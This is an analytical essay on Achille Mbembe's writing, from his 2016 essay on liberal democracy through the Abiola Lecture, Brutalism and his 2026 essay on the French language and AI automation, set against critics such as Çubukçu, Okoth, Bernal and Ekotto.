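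David Marriott doubts that anyone can repair humanism in this way. In *The becoming-black of the world?* (Marriott, 2018), he argues that Mbembe's humanism can include Black people only by asking critics to forget blackness, and that Mbembe treats a "non-racial" humanism as if it were safe from racist thought. Mbembe holds that Europeans formed their idea of the human by contrast with Africans. If so, extending that idea to everyone may preserve the contrast. Marriott reads Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist and theorist of decolonisation who is Mbembe's main guide, as demanding something that would not imitate Europe's promises at all. Mbembe could reply that an idea's origin does not settle what people can later do with it, but to be convincing he would have to specify how the remade idea of the human differs from the old one.

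Ayça Çubukçu of the London School of Economics challenges Mbembe on this point in *Decolonizing humanity* (2021), a review of his essay collection *Out of the Dark Night*. Mbembe writes there that racism splits "humanity itself". Çubukçu answers that humanity is "a contested idea and ideal" that people have imagined in different ways, such as a collection of nations or the two sides of a global class war. She also objects when he describes the hope of living outside the law of the market as "most human". She points out that people have fought and killed for the right to property and were no less human for it. She asks how his ideal of a world beyond race differs from the colour-blind universalism of the French republic, which he himself criticises. Kevin Okoth repeats her main objection in *The Pessimist's Optimist* (London Review of Books, 2025), but also places Mbembe among the Black thinkers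 who criticise Western ideas of "man" in order to amend them.

Çubukçu's objection also applies to the 2016 essay, though she was not writing about it. Mbembe's democratic citizen deliberates and shows self-restraint, while people who long for hierarchy, religion and tradition are "destroyed subjects" with "ruined identities". Many people have wanted those things without having been destroyed. By treating one political temperament as fully human and another as damaged, he risks ranking people in the way he condemns Europeans for doing.

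On its own, the Mail & Guardian text contains only a few hints that support the remade reading. The world whose end Mbembe announces began after the Second World War and included "the long years of decolonisation", so he is not mourning the age of conquest. He says that "we believed" the liberal individual could be the subject of democracy, which allows that the belief may have been wrong. He lists the "cult" of reason among the dogmas that capitalism shared with democracy. And when he complains that statistics will replace people who have "body, history and flesh", he means people fuller than the rational subject of the Enlightenment.

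But these hints are also consistent with an ordinary liberal's regrets. Mbembe mentions slavery, segregation and apartheid without connecting any of them to humanism. He never says that the idea of the human needs repair, and the only new kind of human being he describes is one he dreads. Even the title goes further than the text, in which he predicts a clash between humanism and nihilism without saying which will win.

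## From the essay to Brutalisme and to Mbembe's writing on AI

In the December essay, Mbembe dreads the new kind of human being that digital media are producing. He welcomed a very similar figure in "Future Knowledges", the Abiola Lecture he gave the same year at the African Studies Association's annual meeting in Washington. He did not publish the lecture, but the anthropologists Newell and Pype (2021) summarise it and quote from it in *Decolonizing the Virtual*.

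Mbembe started from the South African student protests and their demand to decolonise the curriculum. Drawing on the anthropologist Jane Guyer, he argued that older African societies would hardly have cared about it, because they constantly revised what they knew and took in ideas from elsewhere. He wanted African and European knowledge to meet on equal terms, not to purge one of the other. He then described how knowledge itself was changing. Brain research was dissolving the boundary between nature and culture, and a computational way of thinking that caters to the market was emerging. He also asked what "afro-computation" might mean. He said that Africans had once treated objects as stores of energy and vitality, and that the mobile phone was reviving something like that relationship. He believed the fusion of people and their devices was producing "an entirely different kind of human being".

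The December essay includes both market-driven computation and a new human being, but it leaves out the African history that had made the new human attractive in Washington. Mbembe had probably not changed his mind, because his next newspaper essay contains both the hope and the dread.

### "Digital before the digital"

*The digital age erases the divide between humans and objects* appeared in the Mail & Guardian on 6 January 2017, fifteen days after the December essay. Mbembe asks why digital technologies have such a hold on Africans and gives two explanations. The first is the habit of repair in African cities, where people take apart worthless things and weld or remix them into useful ones because their survival has depended on it. The second is metaphysical. Precolonial Africans, he says, saw objects as living and changeable, and saw a person as an assemblage who could take on the powers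 of animals, plants and things. Because digital technology offers something similar, he argues that Africa was "digital before the digital".

The metaphysical explanation is the weaker of the two. Smartphones also spread quickly in Finland and Canada, where few people grew up with such a cosmology, and in Africa a shortage of landlines is a simpler reason for their appeal. The comparison also leaves out the companies that own the technology, which try to capture something from phone users, whereas in Mbembe's account people dealt with powerful objects to capture that power for themselves.

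Mbembe is inconsistent about animism, the view that objects have life or spirit. He says early anthropologists "mistook" African relations with objects for animism, and then calls today's fusion of people and devices a return to it.

He turns to the dangers in the second half. He argues that digital media turn human attention into a commodity while shaping people's desires and colonising their unconscious. The December essay did not mention this commercial motive. His deeper worry is about freedom. Modern movements for emancipation tried to stop people from being objects for others to use and throw away, and he asks what future politics has if people now begin to want to be objects. The December essay had described the market making people into objects, not people wanting to become them.

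### A politics without redemption

In *Negative messianism marks our times*, published in the Mail & Guardian on 3 February 2017, Mbembe describes giving the opening address at an all-night festival of ideas in Brooklyn. A few hours earlier, protests had broken out over Trump's order barring many travellers from mostly Muslim countries. Mbembe thought many people in the crowd in the library lobby were frightened.

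Messianism is the expectation that someone will come to redeem the world. In negative messianism, as Mbembe defines it, people have given up on redemption and expect only catastrophe. Its minor form is survivalism, and its major form is a desire for revenge that leads to martyrdom and eventually collective suicide. Its adherents reason that destruction is coming anyway, so they may as well bring it on now.

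This partly defines the "nihilism" of the December essay. But the two forms do not fit together well, since a survivalist who stocks a bunker wants to live. Mbembe also attributes the new enthusiasm for border walls to negative messianism, but voters who want a wall presumably want to protect something they value.

Mbembe's political argument is better than the one he made six weeks earlier. He now says that capitalism's fate "no longer structurally depends" on that of liberal democracy. This is easier to defend than saying the two are incompatible, since capitalism has flourished in China without liberal democracy. He also credits the stability of the post-war order to the balance between markets and social entitlements that Streeck described, without naming Streeck. He even describes a finance capital that reproduces itself through an endless series of debts that nobody can repay.

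He also explains more clearly why the loss of shared facts would damage democracy. Accountability requires evidence, and voters cannot punish a minister for closing a hospital if they cannot agree that it has closed. In December he had said only that facts would count for nothing.

### The replies to the Abiola Lecture

In April 2021 the journal African Studies Review published a forum of replies to the lecture. The forum grew out of two conference panels in 2017. The contributors were not answering the December essay, since one of their main complaints, that Mbembe was too hopeful about technology, would make no sense as a criticism of that essay.

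Newell and Pype, who edited the forum, like the comparison between African cosmologies and digital life but object to the word "precolonial". It suggests a pure, isolated Africa and leaves out the centuries of contact that helped shape African traditions. They also report the anthropologist Peter Geschiere's point that other parts of the world have produced similar philosophies. If so, Africa may still be a good source of ideas about the digital, but Mbembe needs another reason for treating it as special.

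The comparison may also be less comforting than he suggests, because people who look to African traditions for guidance about technology will find warnings as well as wonder. Newell likens smartphones to witches because both drain people's vitality and wealth. Geschiere's earlier research among the Maka of Cameroon describes the *djambe*, a being in a person's belly that enables them to persuade others and gain authority, but also waits for a chance to take control and devour their relatives.

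Newell and Pype agree with another contributor, Bahi, that the lecture neglects African thinkers who had already written about decolonising knowledge, among them Archie Mafeje, Amina Mama and Francis Nyamnjoh. They admit that many of the replies have the same fault. They delayed publication to find more contributors based in Africa, mostly without success.

The anthropologist Victoria Bernal raises the more basic question of who owns the technology. In *Digitality and Decolonization* (2021), she says that Google's algorithms are not neutral and that companies still extract African minerals for the benefit of consumers and corporations in the global North. She thinks Mbembe's remarks on the brain are beside the point. In her view, nobody can decolonise knowledge without decolonising society, which means reparations and the return of stolen property. Her example is the Africa Museum near Brussels,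 which reopened in 2018 after a much-publicised decolonisation. The museum gave slavery a very small display in one corner and kept African websites in a separate room on a lower floor. It also exhibited a giant robot, of a type that directs traffic in several Congolese cities, more or less as a work of art.

Bernal suggests another way in which Africa might be ahead. Africans have lived under colonisers, despots and states of exception, and she thinks digital media are bringing life in the North closer to that experience. People who grew up under a government that watched its citizens know something useful about surveillance, whatever they believe about spirits in objects. This seems a stronger reason to learn from Africa than an ancient affinity with computers.

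### What Mbembe means by brutalism

Mbembe had already carried the animist argument into *Brutalisme*, which came out in French in 2020 and in English, as *Brutalism*, in 2024. The title comes from the architecture of raw concrete. Kevin Okoth explains in the London Review of Books that architecture and politics both arrange materials and bodies, and that brutalism is a form of power that reduces everything to matter. Mbembe is more interested in demolition and the waste it produces than in building. The name is not a perfect fit, because many brutalist buildings were flats, universities and hospitals that post-war welfare states built for the public, so they belong to the settlement whose collapse he laments in 2016.

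The book's third chapter deals with what Mbembe calls digital reason. The Cameroonian novelist and scholar Frieda Ekotto summarises it in her review, *A Dream of Another World*. Digital reason treats the world as data that people can extract and manipulate for their own ends. Institutions can use such data to predict what people will do, as in credit scoring. Mbembe sees in this an old fantasy of omnipotence, a wish for a world in which nothing is unknown. He also thinks that ignorance is growing alongside this knowledge.

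The consequences are clearest at borders. Suppose a consulate refuses a student a visa because other young men with his nationality and bank balance have overstayed. The officer is reasoning like the lender, but the student cannot try another consulate. Mbembe uses the term "border-bodies" for people whose race and class expose them to this calculation wherever they go, while others cross the same border easily. He divides humanity into the solvent and the insolvent, and into those who travel and those who wander.

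Mbembe thinks that people without money or skills that employers want become surplus, because capitalism once needed the poor as workers but now has no use for many of them. It leaves them in camps, slums and prisons. At the extreme, they are "unable to be exploited at all". Okoth complicates this with the example of refugees who do small online tasks from their camps. They earn no regular wage, but somebody still profits from their work. Mbembe's larger warning, that much of humanity could become surplus in the future, does not depend on the extreme case.

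Several of the December essay's ideas return in the book, sometimes with similar wording.

| Subject | December essay (2016) | *Brutalism* (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge will mean knowledge for the market | Knowledge is valid only if someone can make money from it |
| The person | Statistics will replace people with "body, history and flesh" | The digital public is "without either body or flesh" |
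| Government | Europe is sliding into liberal authoritarianism | Brutalism goes with "authoritarian liberalism" |
| The poor | People with nothing to sell will meet contempt | People without skills or money become surplus |

The last row shows the largest change, from contempt to being surplus. A government could in principle persuade people to give up contempt, because it is an attitude. Being surplus is an economic position, so treating people politely doesn't change it if employers still have no jobs for them. The book therefore goes beyond the mood described in the essay and offers an explanation.

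*Brutalism* also covers far more subjects than the 2016 essay. The essay lists ecological destruction and militarised borders among its forecasts, but in *Brutalism* Mbembe treats the using up of the Earth and the caging of migrants as parts of one system. Dogfinance's *Penser l'Afrique de l'anthropocène*, a notice for one of his talks, describes brutalism as an interlocking of economic, electronic and biological reason. Ekotto recounts a chapter in which Mbembe imagines technology stimulating the brain's pleasure zones directly, so that sex no longer requires physical contact.

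That chapter also extends the essay's portrait of men who want their masculinity back. Mbembe traces the link between virility and domination to the plantation and the colony, where men used sex to exert power over enslaved and colonised people. He thinks digital technology is weakening this order by making room for more kinds of bodies and genders, and that some people react with "genital panic". The essay traces the men's loss to economic injury, while the book presents it as partly real and not obviously regrettable.

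The book proposes a remedy that Mbembe calls a politics of reparation. He argues that nobody can own the Earth exclusively and that everyone should be free to move across it. He draws on African ideas of identity as growing out of relations with other beings, and on the objects that Europeans took from Africa and misread as idols. He thinks returning the objects is not enough unless Europe also admits what it destroyed.

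The December essay prefigured *Brutalism* in its account of markets, calculation and contempt for the unprofitable, but it did not anticipate the book's theory of brutalism or its politics of repair. The January essay is in some ways closer to *Brutalism*, since it describes the fusion of people and objects and a capitalism that discards things ever faster, and uses the phrase "digital before the digital", which reappears in the book. In *Brutalism* Mbembe also stops mourning the self-governing individual and wants to move beyond the Western idea of a fixed identity on which that individual depends.

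### Two reviews

Okoth finds *Brutalism* confusing and self-indulgent. He says it feels rushed, repeats passages from Mbembe's earlier books almost verbatim, and contains too many ideas and references to form a coherent vision. The newspaper essays support the charge of repetition. Mbembe uses a sentence about the "convergence, and at times fusion" of people and technologies in the Abiola Lecture, in January and again in February, and he repeats the December line about the liberal individual almost unchanged in January. A columnist may reasonably repeat himself for new readers. The more serious problem is that Mbembe also repeats old assumptions without offering new evidence.

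Okoth's political objection is more serious. Mbembe writes that "Europe has taken things from us that it can never give back", that Africans will learn to live with the loss, and that Europe must take responsibility. Okoth is astonished at how far this relies on Western goodwill when European companies are still extracting Africa's raw materials and powerful states ignore international law. He connects this reliance with Mbembe's decision to help President Emmanuel Macron plan a France-Africa summit in 2021, which critics saw as a publicity stunt. Goodwill has achieved a little, such as France's return of 26 royal treasures to Benin that same year. But giving up museum objects is a far smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up access to uranium, and Mbembe does not explain what would make Europe accept a large sacrifice.

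Ekotto is much warmer. She calls the book "densely packed yet illuminating" and values its glimpses of another way to organise the world, such as the idea that every country has a population abroad and might think about its borders accordingly. But she says reading it can feel like scrolling through an academic darknet. She also regrets that Mbembe does not engage deeply with African cultural production, and names the novelist Akwaeke Emezi and the artist Wangechi Mutu among those who have long addressed his themes. The forum's editors had made a similar complaint about his engagement with African scholars. Ekotto's criticism is fair to this book but not to all his work, since Amos Tutuola and Sony Labou Tansi are central to *Critique of Black Reason*.

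### French, AI and the automation of existence

In April 2026 Mbembe discussed his career, Africa's colonial inheritance and politics "from below" with two political scientists in Montreal. *Conversation avec Achille Mbembe* (2026), the introduction to the transcript by the host institute, CÉRIUM, does not list technology among the themes. But his essay on language and AI, *La langue française à l'ère de l'automatisation intégrale* (2026), also centres on ordinary people making their own history. It appeared in the magazine Le Grand Continent on 13 October, and an English translation followed in December.

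Mbembe (2026), in *The French Language in the Era of Total Automation*, begins with a royal ordinance of 1539 that required legal documents to be written in French clear enough to need no interpretation. He denies that this or any other decree explains why hundreds of millions of people now speak the language. Sailors, traders, teachers and missionaries carried it abroad, and in Africa it arrived with military conquest. But Africans then "conquered" French. They worked out what they could get from it and grafted their own speech onto it, until it became an African language. He says that local languages did not systematically die out and that both sides gained. He expects creolisation, in which languages mix and change one another, to matter more in the future than people speaking several separate languages.

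This is the most hopeful of his arguments about how people absorb what others have forced on them. It also avoids the forum's objection to the word "precolonial", because it describes contact and mixture and doesn't assume an untouched African past. He still describes societies as open and adaptable, as he did in the Abiola Lecture, but he now shows them applying those qualities to something specific.

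Artificial intelligence is the first of three considerations Mbembe raises about this future. He describes a project, driven by Big Tech, for the "total automation of existence" through the processing of enormous quantities of data. He says the companies aim to replace social organisations and institutions with connected objects, services and apps. His examples are Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT, which students now use as a personal tutor to correct their writing and suggest what to write about. He thinks such tools are changing both language and how people learn it.

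Much of this continues the argument of 2016. Algorithms still extend calculation into areas of life that used to escape it, and mediating institutions are still weakening. But in the 2016 essay, people were abandoning these institutions because they thought they could do without mediation. Now, Mbembe argues, companies are replacing them on purpose. He had blamed finance capital and an impersonal market, and he now blames an industry. That makes the argument easier to test and act on, since governments can regulate companies more easily than they can change people's unconscious. But he overstates it. A student who asks ChatGPT to correct her essay has not replaced her school, and his examples don't show that the companies want her to.

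His two stories are also connected. A tutoring program that corrects errors needs a standard of correct French. In Abidjan people say *s'enjailler* for having a good time, and a tutor that marked it as a mistake would be enforcing something like the king's ideal of 1539, on far more people than the king could reach. A tutor that had learned from Ivorian writing might help the word spread instead. Africans could remake French without permission because nobody owned it. The companies that build the tutors decide what those tutors learn and correct, so conquering AI in the same way would probably require Africans to own some of it.
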